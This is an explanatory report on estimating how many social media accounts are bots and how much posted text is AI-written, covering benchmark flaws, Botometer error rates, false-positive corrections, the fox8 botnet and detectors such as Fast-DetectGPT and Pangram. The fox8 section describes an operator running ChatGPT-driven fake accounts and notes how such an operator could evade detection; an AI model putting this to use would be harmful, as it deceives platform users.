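By the early 2020s, bot detectors had near-perfect reported accuracy on the standard datasets of labelled accounts. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They tried to separate bots from people in 11 of these datasets with a single decision tree that used at most four yes-or-no questions per account. On most of the datasets where they could make the comparison, the tree came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy.

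A single question could correctly classify 98% of the accounts in one widely used dataset. One version of that question was about the word "earthquake". The people in the dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to users who tweeted the word and asked them for details. Those who answered were clearly human, so they were reused as examples of real people. A classifier trained on this dataset could therefore score almost perfectly by labeling accounts that tweeted about earthquakes as human.

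In another dataset, Twibot-20, checking only whether an account had a verified badge classified 82% of accounts correctly. Its creators had labelled every verified account as human. For the other accounts they relied on paid annotators, and *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network* lists the signs these annotators looked for, such as unoriginal or repeated tweets and links to advertising. The creators kept an account only if at least four of five annotators agreed about it, which makes the labels cleaner but removes the difficult accounts from the test.

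The honeypot collection that Botometer started from had a similar weakness. Two questions about an account were enough for 91% accuracy, and its creation date was an important one. The team had collected spam accounts for about eight months from December 2009, and very few of them had been created more than a month before the collection began. Hays and colleagues suggest that active spam accounts may not last long before Twitter suspends them. Botometer also uses account age, so some of its score of 0.95 on this collection may come from the same quirk.

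To test whether simple rules also work on other datasets, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%. The random forests scored between 71% and 83% on unseen accounts from the datasets used in training. They usually scored much lower on the left-out dataset, for example 55% on Twibot-20 and 52% and 53% on two others. They did well mainly where the left-out dataset shared accounts or collection methods with the rest.

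These programs used only a few basic features, such as the numbers of followers and tweets, but the same features had worked much better on familiar datasets. When Hays and colleagues trained programs on one dataset and tested them on another, adding every feature the two datasets shared made little difference. In *Social Bots*, Botometer's developers report the same pattern in their own experiments.

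A near-perfect benchmark score may therefore reflect how the dataset was assembled more than any lasting difference between bots and people. This doesn't prove that Botometer was wrong about any particular account. Checking that requires looking at the accounts themselves. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) examined hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots and found no bots among them.

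### The end of free Twitter data

In 2023, after Musk's takeover, Twitter ended free access to its programming interface, the channel through which software requests data in bulk. Many research projects stopped or went on hold. In 2025, X charged $5,000 a month for a million posts. Ng and Carley calculated that collecting their 5 billion tweets again at that rate would cost $25 million and take 416 years.

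Other platforms offered no easy replacement. Facebook had long been unwilling to share data on individual accounts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, but when Botometer's developers wrote their chapter, it was unclear how much data researchers would actually get. So outsiders lost their main source of data within months of ChatGPT's release, when they needed new examples to train their classifiers.

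### The fox8 botnet

Before they lost that access, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of the Observatory on Social Media used it to find a network of AI-run accounts through refusals posted by mistake. When a user asks ChatGPT for something that OpenAI forbids, it may return a stock refusal that begins by identifying it as an AI language model. Operators who post the model's output without checking it sometimes publish these refusals.

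Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, but most of these accounts were not bots. They checked a sample of 100 accounts by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people sharing or joking about ChatGPT's answers.

Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, whose address resembled that of a real news outlet. All three sites were registered within two days in February 2023, shared a server address, republished articles from established media and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts in their search results that linked to at least one of the sites. They concluded that these accounts belonged to a single botnet, which they named after fox8.news.

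Each account looked plausible. The average one had 74 followers and about 150 tweets, and most were over seven years old. Many posted stolen selfies. The accounts mixed original tweets, replies and retweets, and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They followed, answered and retweeted one another. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was about 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

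The botnet posted more than a thousand refusals and similar slips. About 81% followed requests for harmful or hateful content, but harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so this doesn't mean that most of its tweets were hateful. About 12% came from requests that the model couldn't fulfil, such as reading a particular tweet to reply to it. The operator was evidently using ChatGPT to hold conversations as well as write posts.

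With a threshold of 2.5 on its scale from 0 to 5, Botometer missed practically all of the fox8 accounts. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and the accounts' profiles and activity looked human by the standards it had learned.

Programs that look for AI-written text did little better. GPTZero put the probability of AI authorship near zero even for tweets in which the model had identified itself. OpenAI's detector was more promising. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and tested the result on the 1,140 bots and an equal number of people. At the best threshold, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84.

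Yang and Menczer then applied the same threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815, or 41%. They believed that AI-run accounts were still rare on Twitter, so they examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores. Only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen".

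The fox8 accounts were exposed by their coordination, since they shared links and hashtags and regularly replied to each other. An operator who gave every account different links and kept the accounts from interacting would have left far fewer traces, and a simple filter would have caught the refusals before anyone saw them. Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, but a search that finds only careless operators can't show how many careful ones there are. Yang and Menczer also couldn't be sure that ChatGPT had written everything the accounts posted.

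Ng and Carley later had three newer, openly available language models write 20 tweets each about the coronavirus and ran the tweets through BotHunter. The average score was 0.69, just below the 0.7 threshold they had used for their main estimate but above the 0.5 that many other studies use, so whether BotHunter caught the tweets depends on the threshold. The experiment also tested only 60 tweets on one subject, rather than accounts with histories and followers.

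### TRACE-Bot and unseen accounts

Several teams have since built detectors specifically for AI-run accounts. TRACE-Bot, designed by Wang and colleagues, uses three kinds of evidence. The first is the account's profile, including its text and numbers such as the follower count. The second is how repetitive the account's activity is. TRACE-Bot writes the activity as a string of letters, with a different letter for original posts, retweets and replies, and measures how much a standard compression program can shrink the string, since repetitive strings shrink more. The third is the scores that two detectors of AI-written text give each tweet. A small neural network then classifies the account using all three.

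Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on two datasets. Fox8-23 contains the 1,140 fox8 bots and the 1,140 people whom Yang and Menczer had matched with them. BotSim-24 contains 1,906 bots from a simulated social network and 1,000 human accounts. They trained the model on a random 60% of each dataset, adjusted it using another 20%, and tested it on the remaining 20%. TRACE-Bot classified 98.46% of the test accounts correctly on Fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24. Among the 456 test accounts from Fox8-23, it missed three bots and wrongly flagged four people.

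Such accuracy is unlikely to hold for accounts from another operator. All the bots in Fox8-23 came from one botnet, fox8, so the random split put accounts with the same owner, the same purpose and much the same style into both training and testing. Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a bot named "BTC Hope", whose profile was full of cryptocurrency hashtags. A program can become very good at finding other fox8 accounts by learning what a fox8 profile looks like, much as an earlier program could learn that humans tweet about earthquakes.

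The human accounts in Fox8-23 make the task even easier. Yang and Menczer took them from older datasets, whose tweets were posted years before ChatGPT, to be sure that people had written the tweets. The bots' tweets are therefore more recent, and references to recent events or fashions could identify a bot even though they have nothing to do with automation.

Wang and colleagues' own results support this suspicion. When they removed the activity data and the tweet scores, leaving only the profile, accuracy stayed at 98.46% on Fox8-23 and rose to 99% on BotSim-24. With only the scores from the AI-text detectors, accuracy was about 82% on Fox8-23 and 80% on BotSim-24. The model's accuracy therefore came mostly from the profile, which is also the part that an operator can most easily change.

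TRACE-Bot mostly held up well when the amount of training data and the ratio of bots to people changed, but it was never trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Results from rival detectors suggest how much that could matter. SEBot, a graph-based method, reached 93% on Fox8-23 but only 60% on BotSim-24, and LMBot, which is based on a language model, fell from 90% to 49%. The paper acknowledges that TRACE-Bot has not been thoroughly tested on scripted bots, or tested at all on other platforms or in other languages.

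Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, found similarly mixed results when they reviewed research published up to 2024. Some studies reported detection accuracy above 98% under controlled conditions, while others found that up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection.

A better test of TRACE-Bot would use a botnet from a different operator and human accounts from the same months. Researchers would need to find that botnet without relying on the features they wanted to test, and they would now have to pay X for much of the data.

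## From detector scores to a share of the population

Most published estimates of the share of bots come from running a detector on a collection of accounts and counting how many it flags. That count includes people flagged by mistake and leaves out the bots the detector misses. These two errors cancel out only by chance, so the flagged share rarely equals the true share.

### Botometer on easy accounts

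Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured how often Botometer, the detector used for many older estimates, mistook humans for bots and bots for humans. They wanted accounts that a person could easily classify. The human accounts included members of the German parliament and the US Congress. Many of the bots came from an online directory of creative Twitter bots, most of which were openly labelled as bots. They also used 27 German-language bots and the accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand. They used a script to request a score for every account each day for three months in 2019, and obtained usable results for 4,134 accounts.

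About 40% of those accounts were bots, far more than on Twitter. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore drew 100,000 accounts from the collection at random, with repeats, so that 15% were bots, the top of the range Varol and colleagues estimated for Twitter. They then applied a strict threshold of 0.76, which Keller and Klinger had used in a study of German parties' followers. Precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.20, so 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people and Botometer missed 80% of the bots.

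The usual test statistic, AUC, did not reflect this. Botometer's AUC was 0.85 both before and after Rauchfleisch and Kaiser changed the mix of accounts, because AUC is calculated by comparing one bot with one person at a time and does not depend on how rare bots are.

The results were much worse when all the humans were German politicians. With the directory's bots again making up 15% of the accounts, precision fell to 0.24 and recall to 0.10. Most of these bots posted in English, so the German accounts worsened the results through false positives. The precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 5.6%, compared with about 2.45% for the whole collection. Botometer's AUC was 0.77 with the German politicians, compared with 0.93 when the same bots were mixed with members of Congress.

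An account's label could also change from day to day. About 27% of the directory's bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. So did 7.4% of the German politicians, but only 0.6% of the American ones. Botometer's score is based on an account's latest tweets, so it can change as the account's activity does. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University saw similar switching with another detector, including one account whose label changed between bot and human 19 times. A study that collects its scores on a single day may therefore be hard to replicate.

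Botometer's developers replied in the 2020 paper introducing the tool's fourth version that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated, in which case a high score would not be a mistake. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found automation in one account, whose owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter automatically. Most of the others had been largely inactive.

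The developers' objection about the tool's age was stronger. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had tested the third version, and they agreed that the fourth was more accurate overall, but still thought it had too little training data in other languages. Botometer's website had also warned users against picking an arbitrary threshold and treating every account above it as a bot, so researchers who did this share some of the blame.

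### Correcting the count

Researchers who know a detector's recall and false-positive rate can work back from the flagged share to the true one. The flagged accounts are the bots that the detector catches plus the people it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

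For Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's 100,000 accounts, a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.20 imply these counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bots | 3,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Humans | 2,085 | 82,915 | 85,000 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

By the raw count, 5.1% of accounts are bots, about a third of the true share. The false-positive rate is 2,085 out of 85,000, or about 2.45%. The corrected share is therefore (5.085 − 2.45) / (20 − 2.45), or 15%. This has to match the true share here, because the error rates come from the same accounts.

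Now suppose that only 1% of the 100,000 accounts are bots. The same detector catches 200 of the 1,000 bots and wrongly flags about 2,430 of the 99,000 people. The raw count is 2.6%, more than twice the true share, and over 90% of the flagged accounts belong to people. The flagged share has only halved, even though the true share has fallen by a factor of 15. With these error rates, the raw count is too high when bots make up less than about 3% of accounts and too low when they make up more.

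Pinterest uses the same formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate something even rarer, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). If 0.1% of views go to such posts and the labelling program wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of what it flags is a mistake. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's example, the false-positive rate is nearly half the measured share.

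Small mistakes in the error rates can change the corrected share a lot. If the false-positive rate were 3.5% instead of 2.45%, the same flagged share would give just under 10% bots instead of 15%, and if it were 1.5%, about 19%. Uncertainty of that size is normal, since a team that tests its detector on 1,000 known humans and sees 25 false flags has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way from chance alone. Cutting the margin to 0.2 points would require testing around 23,000 humans, all of them correctly labelled.

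Error rates from a different group of accounts can be even more misleading. Keller and Klinger had put the share of bots among German parties' followers at 9.9%. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the German politicians, a recall of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, gives an implausible 98% or so. Members of parliament tweet differently from ordinary party followers, and a bot in a directory of creative projects has little in common with one bought to inflate a party's following. The formula also divides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, which is only 4.4 percentage points here, so any error is magnified.

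Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating error rates from a random part of the sample they are measuring. Bot researchers can do much the same by manually checking a substantial sample of the accounts classified as bots and of those classified as human, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend. In the example above, a team would find that about 59% of the 5,085 flagged accounts and 12.6% of the 94,915 unflagged ones were bots. The team could then estimate a total of about 15,000 bots without using error rates measured on other accounts.

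Many teams check only the flagged accounts, but four-fifths of the bots in this example are among the unflagged ones. Hand-checking also works only if the checkers can recognise a bot. Varol and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about the bots of 2016, and AI-run accounts are probably harder to recognise.

### Calibration and BotPercent

A threshold discards information, since an account that scores 0.77 counts the same as one that scores 0.99. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the accounts scoring 0.30 were bots, researchers could add them up to estimate the number of bots. A hundred accounts scoring 0.30 would then contribute 30 expected bots, even though each one is probably not a bot.

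*BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) estimates the share of bots in a whole Twitter community by combining eight classifiers. Two use features of the account, two use its profile description and latest 20 tweets, and four use the network of accounts around it. Tan and colleagues trained them on nine merged datasets with about 1.2 million users, hoping that varied data would help them work on unfamiliar accounts too.

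They calibrated each classifier with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. The researchers choose the number that best fits labelled accounts they have set aside. For example, a raw score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95%. Dividing that score by 2 lowers the probability to 82%, which makes an overconfident classifier less confident. Temperature scaling can't move an account from one side of 50% to the other, so on its own it would not change how many accounts a classifier flags.

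BotPercent then combines the eight probabilities, giving some classifiers more weight than others, and labels each account as a bot or a human. Its estimate is the percentage of accounts labelled as bots. Calibration affects this estimate only by changing how much each classifier contributes. Because the estimate still comes from counting yes-or-no decisions, the errors that distort a count of flagged accounts can distort it too.

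Tan and colleagues tested BotPercent on communities with known shares of bots. The first ten communities, drawn from a benchmark called TwiBot-22, had 10,000 users each, half of them bots. In all ten, BotPercent came closer to 50% than eight existing detectors, including Botometer. Detectors based on features or text generally underestimated the share of bots, and those based on networks overestimated it. The team then assembled communities of 5,000 users with between 10% and 90% bots, and BotPercent's estimates stayed close to the true shares.

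This is a better test than the usual accuracy score because it checks the share of bots, which is the number people want. But the test communities came from TwiBot-22, which was one of BotPercent's nine training datasets. The test also included no communities with fewer than 10% bots, where false positives distort the estimate most.

Calibration can also fail when the share of bots on a platform differs from the share in the labelled data. Suppose half of the labelled accounts are bots, and one account's features are equally typical of bots and people. The probability that this account is a bot should be 50%. On a platform where 5% of accounts are bots, it should be 5%. A system that still gave such accounts 50% would greatly overstate the number of bots on that platform.

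In its best-known result, BotPercent attributed around 8% to 14% of interactions with one of Elon Musk's Twitter polls to bots. In the November 2022 poll, Musk asked whether to reinstate Donald Trump's account. Twitter doesn't reveal who votes in a poll, so the estimate covers accounts that publicly interacted with the post, not the votes themselves.

### Who gets into the sample

Even a perfect detector would give the share of bots only among the accounts it examined. Tan and colleagues found that in December 2022, bots were much more common among Twitter accounts that commented on cryptocurrency celebrities' tweets than among those that commented on other celebrities' tweets. They were also more common under the posts of strongly partisan news outlets than under those of centrist ones.

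A sample of posts about a heated debate leaves out everyone who isn't discussing it, including the many users who only read. Picking posts at random also favours accounts that post a lot. The sample can still represent the debate fairly, but not the whole platform.

Estimates can vary by topic even within a single company's results. Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells software for finding fake accounts, studied tweets about the 2022 US midterm elections. Its *Midterms 2022 Overview* reported that inauthentic activity was 1% to 3% in tweets about the national contest but 6% to 9% in tweets about the Senate race in Georgia. Neither range is an estimate for Twitter as a whole.

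### Cyabra's election figures

Cyabra also estimated that as many as 1 in 4 replies on X about Georgia's race for governor came from inauthentic accounts, a figure WSB-TV broadcast in November 2026. To interpret it, readers would need to know what Cyabra counts as inauthentic, which replies it looked at and how often it misclassifies accounts.

The definition is Cyabra's own. WSB-TV reports that the company did not determine who operated the accounts or whether they were in the United States. Hundreds of them showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another in the same conversations. Such timing is less suspicious during a televised debate than at a quiet time, because real viewers also tend to react at the same moments.

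Using replies as the sample probably pushed the figure up. Cyabra's *How Fake Results Outran the Count on Election Day* summarizes the company's midterm research, which found that coordinated fake accounts were concentrated in the replies on candidates' own X accounts.

The biggest gap is the missing error rates. Cyabra describes its method as "proprietary algorithms and behavioral analysis", and its brief public summaries of the midterm research give neither recall nor a false-positive rate. Suppose its software catches 80% of inauthentic replies and flags 25% of all replies. The true inauthentic share is then about 27% if the software wrongly flags 5% of genuine replies, about 15% if it wrongly flags 15%, as Varol and colleagues' detector did with people's accounts, and about 8% if it wrongly flags 20%.

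The error rates would have to be for replies, and these may be higher than the rates for accounts. If the software misclassifies one very active person as fake, it adds many replies to the total.

Cyabra has made some mistakes of this kind. The Norwegian fact-checking site Faktisk.no found that several X profiles Cyabra had presented as fake belonged to real people. It repeatedly asked the company for the full list of accounts and an explanation of the method, but received no explanation. A few errors don't establish a false-positive rate, but these are worrying because a company would presumably choose its clearest cases as examples.

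Cyabra also has a commercial interest in the subject, which is another reason to want error rates that someone else can check. It sells software that detects fake accounts, and its *Form 424B3*, a share prospectus, offers investors up to 14 million shares.

The company's other election figures are hard to compare with the one for Georgia, because they are shares of different things. Burnett and Coster (2024) reported for Reuters that Cyabra considered 15% of the X accounts that praised Trump and criticised Biden to be fake, against 7% of the accounts that did the reverse. The difference may be real, or the software may have wrongly flagged Trump's supporters as fake more often than Biden's. Ruling that out would require separate false-positive rates for the two groups.

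For a presidential debate later that year, Cyabra's *US Elections Disinformation Tracker* attributed 18% of debate-related "conversations" on X to fake accounts. Cyabra's *Analyzing Fake Profiles’ Impact on Romania’s Election Crisis* reports that fake accounts made up 16% of the accounts discussing one controversy but produced 34% of the engagement on a related post by the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. A headline about the controversy could sound reassuring or alarming depending on which figure it used.

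The most recent figure covers only Election Day, which Cyabra describes as the peak. *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms, report finds* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives Cyabra's estimate that 18.7% of X posts about five races that day came from inauthentic accounts. Cyabra's summaries differ on how widespread the activity was. One mentions coordinated fake accounts in five of six races, while another, on the page for *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026*, mentions coordinated inauthentic activity in all six. The summaries may be based on different measures or different stages of the research.

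The 6% to 9% for Georgia in 2022 and the 25% for Georgia in 2026 don't show a trend in fake activity, even if both are accurate, because the earlier range describes tweets about a Senate race and the later figure is the highest level among replies about a race for governor.

Political campaigns also use counts of fake accounts against their opponents. Steyer for Governor's *New report uncovers coordinated smear campaign involving more than 3,100 fake accounts* accuses rival California candidate Xavier Becerra's campaign, or groups working to help him, of running the accounts. To judge how much of the conversation was fake, readers would also need to know how many accounts the analysts examined and how many real people they flagged by mistake. Linking the accounts to Becerra's side would take different evidence, such as payments or shared log-ins.

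## Measuring how much of what is posted is AI-written

Researchers without reliable data on accounts can use the text of posts to estimate how many were written by a language model. They need only the text, which outsiders can collect far more easily than log-in records or follower lists. Some detectors measure how predictable a passage is, while others are trained on labelled examples to recognise AI writing.

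### Scoring a text by its probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on AI-text detection, the model assigns probabilities of 37% to "Joe", 24% to "Biden" and 11% to "Donald" as the next token after "President". A researcher can run the same calculation on a finished text to see how probable each of its tokens was.

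*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models tend to choose probable words because they learned from many people's writing. A person writing to express a particular meaning often chooses a word that has a low probability under the model. But probability alone is a poor test, because text on some subjects is more predictable than on others, whoever writes it.

Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, therefore compares a passage with alternatives to itself. It goes through the passage token by token and draws other tokens that the model might have put in each place, always keeping the original words that came before. By default it does this 10,000 times. The score is

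d = (log p − μ) / σ

where log p is the logarithm of the probability of the passage's actual words, μ is the average of the same quantity for the alternatives, and σ is the alternatives' standard deviation. If the passage has a log probability of −300, and the alternatives average −330 with a standard deviation of 10, the score is 3.

A high score means the passage's words are more probable than the alternatives, which suggests a language model wrote it. In Bao and colleagues' tests, AI-written passages typically scored around 3 and human-written ones around 0. Whoever uses the detector chooses a threshold between them.

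Someone checking a text seldom knows which model might have written it, so detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT use small, openly available models in its place. With these substitutes, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of stories written by ChatGPT while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. GPT-4 was harder to detect, and catching 89% of its output meant accepting a false-positive rate of nearly 10%. The versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 tested are now several generations old.

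The formula also shows why short posts are hard to classify. Suppose each token of an AI-written text is, on average, 0.2 standard deviations more probable than its alternatives. The sum of these differences grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The score for a passage of n tokens is therefore about 0.2 × √n, so a 25-token reply scores about 1 and a 225-token comment about 3. Human-written passages have scores that vary around 0, and quite a few will reach 1 by chance.

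### Learning from examples

Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection, takes the other approach. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe training a neural network on pairs of texts. For each human text they select, a language model writes a "mirror" with closely matching content. For example, it might give an essay a title and write a new essay under that title. Since both texts cover the same subject, the network has to learn differences in how they are written.

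Most such pairs are easy to tell apart, and the network soon stops learning from them. Emi and Spero therefore run the partly trained network on a large pool of human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, and collect the ones it wrongly flags as AI-written. They add these documents and AI-written mirrors of them to the training data, then train the network again.

They reported 99% accuracy on 1,976 documents. In a more informative test, they trained a version without any emails and ran it on staff emails from Enron, an energy company, that became public after the company collapsed. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them as AI-written. After they added most of the emails to the training data, the network made no errors on the 1,000 they had held back. A trained classifier's false-positive rate therefore depends on whether its training data included similar writing, and a rate measured on essays or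 news may not hold for social media posts.

Probability-based detectors need no such training, but they make other mistakes. Emi and Spero point out that these detectors can flag the Declaration of Independence as AI-written, because it appears so often in language models' training data that the models can predict it almost word for word.

### Long comments on Reddit, 2022 to 2024

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, used Fast-DetectGPT to look for AI-written text on Reddit. They chose it because it was fast enough to process millions of comments, and because trained classifiers tend to do worse on conversation than on the news and essays usually used to train them.

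The researchers selected 51 of the 1,000 communities with the most subscribers and collected everything posted there from January 2022 to December 2024, including about 38 million comments. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, or very roughly 190 words, which left about 9 million. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector's estimated probability was 0.99 or higher.

In most communities and months, the share was very low. The table gives the highest monthly share in each of the study's five categories of community.

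| Category | Community | Month | Share of long comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Identity | r/teenagers | February 2023 | 8.46% |
| Social support | r/malefashionadvice | July 2023 | 7.69% |
| Information seeking | r/askscience | July 2023 | 6.33% |
| Chit-chat | r/funny | May 2023 | 3.13% |
| Discussion | r/politics | September 2023 | 1.28% |

The low figure for r/politics is the most relevant to public opinion. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people who come to argue want to express their views in their own words. r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth also had little AI text. Shares were sometimes higher among posts that start a thread. In r/changemyview, where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion, the detector flagged 3.45% of long posts in the third quarter of 2024.

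Comments flagged as AI-written scored about as well with readers as other comments. La Cava and colleagues compared the two groups' upvotes minus downvotes within the same community and month. They found no consistent difference in 76 of 102 comparisons, and the flagged comments scored higher in 25. They did not match comments by topic or by the author's popularity, so this is weak evidence that readers liked the AI text more.

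La Cava and colleagues call their estimates very conservative. Their threshold of 0.99 certainly is, since lowering it to 0.95 doubled the estimated share. The minimum length also makes their count of AI-written comments conservative, because it excludes all the short ones. But chatbots tend to be wordy, so the percentage of comments written by AI could well be lower among all comments than among long ones. The study has no data on the 29 million comments below the minimum length.

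They also mention an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, who ran a trained classifier on 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that about 2.5% were AI-written. Both studies suggest that the AI-written share is small, though Sun and colleagues' detector later did badly in an independent test, described below.

### Text from before ChatGPT as a check

Hardly anyone posted AI-written text before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Nearly all the earlier posts that a detector flags are therefore false positives, so researchers can estimate its false-positive rate without labeling posts by hand.

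The Reddit data includes ten months from before ChatGPT's release. In most communities the first measurable rise came in November 2022, as one would expect if the detector works. The exception was r/teenagers, where the detector was already flagging comments before then. La Cava and colleagues looked at some of these comments and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to simpler text generators that predated ChatGPT.

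Some of the 8.46% peak in r/teenagers, the highest in the comment data, may be human writing. Fast-DetectGPT gives high scores to text made of the words a language model rates as most probable, and someone who types the same phrase over and over produces such text. Bored teenagers seem a likelier source of these repetitive comments than AI. The same doubt applies to r/socialism, where the detector flagged 7.53% of long posts in the last quarter of 2022, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that quarter.

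The check found a much larger problem on LinkedIn. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used an open model from Pangram to score nearly a million posts from June 2025 to February 2026. The model classified 23.16% of them as "AI-generated", but it also classified 6.56% of 109,355 older posts, from between 2012 and March 2022, the same way.

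Correcting for false positives at that rate lowers the 23.16% to about 18% if the model detects all AI-written posts. If it detects 80% of them, the corrected figure is about 23%. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the share of AI-written LinkedIn posts that the model detects, so either figure could be right.

Wu and colleagues' false-positive rate may be unusually high. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, used the same open model on web pages. It counted any score of 0.2 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a sign of AI authorship, but flagged only around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The average old LinkedIn post in Wu and colleagues' data scored 0.39. LinkedIn's promotional style may resemble AI writing more than the style of ordinary web pages does. Wu and colleagues also ran the model in a compressed form that takes less memory,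 which may have distorted its scores.

False-positive rates vary so much with the kind of text that a single rate for a whole dataset can mislead. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used web pages from before 2022 to estimate separate rates by language, text length, type of domain and how well connected the site was. After correcting for false positives and missed AI text, they estimated that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Pew had flagged 10% of the English-language pages it sampled a month earlier. Both figures are for web pages rather than social media. They may differ partly because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and adjusted for AI text that the detectors missed.

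People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it. If they do, a detector will wrongly flag more human posts from 2026 than from 2021, so tests on old text will underestimate its current rate of false positives.

### What Pangram's users saw

Most of these studies collect posts without knowing whether anyone read them. In April 2026, Pangram released a Chrome extension that checks social media posts as the user scrolls past. Some users agreed to share their results, and on 9 July the company published figures for 1,002,627 posts on five platforms. It left out posts under 50 words.

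According to PPC Land, Pangram's detector classified 13.8% of all these posts, and 25.72% of those over 250 words, as fully AI-generated. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the shares by platform.

| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts of over 250 words |
|---|---:|---:|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
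| Substack | 12% | 10% |

These figures leave out posts that people wrote partly with AI. Of the long "articles" on X, for example, Pangram classified 23.9% as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as AI-assisted or mixed.

The widely repeated figure that one in four posts is AI-written is an average across the sites where Pangram's users happened to spend their time. LinkedIn accounted for about a third of all the posts and 62% of those flagged as AI-written. For people who mainly read long posts on Reddit, the figure would be closer to one in eight.

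Even within Reddit, the share of AI-written posts people see depends on whether they read replies or the posts that start threads. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit posts in the data, and 98.1% of the replies were human-written. Of the posts that started a thread, 11.6% were AI-written. The gap remained when Pangram compared posts of similar length.

This data's great strength is that every post in it appeared on a real person's screen. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* points out that earlier studies could have been counting pages nobody visits. The data still doesn't measure exposure, because Pangram counted each post once, whether one user saw it or a thousand did. The AI share of what people read is therefore lower than the table suggests if the most popular posts are more often human-written than the rest, and higher if they are more often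 AI-written.

The users also selected themselves by installing an AI detector and agreeing to share their data. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a "lower bound", since people who install a detector are likely to mute or block accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but people may also install a detector because their feeds are full of AI text, or because they work in technology and follow others who use AI heavily. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Researchers at Rutgers University have built a similar extension, *Social AI Feed Detector*, to study the X and LinkedIn feeds of consenting participants. Their results could help answer this if they recruit a more typical group of users.

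Pangram, which sells the detector that produced these numbers, reports a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. In Pew's tests, Pangram 3.3, the version used for the browsing data, flagged very few web pages from before ChatGPT, which gives some outside support for a low rate. Nobody has published the same check of this version on social media posts from before ChatGPT.

For LinkedIn, the exact false-positive rate hardly matters. Even if Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 6.56% of human posts there, the rate Wu and colleagues found for the open model, at least 37% of long posts would still be AI-written. Reddit's figures are more sensitive to these errors. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of human posts, about two-thirds of the 3% of shorter Reddit posts it flagged as AI-written would actually be human-written.

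### Imitations of real users

To test detectors on short posts, researchers need examples whose authorship is known, but they rarely know who wrote a real post. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* by having language models impersonate real users.

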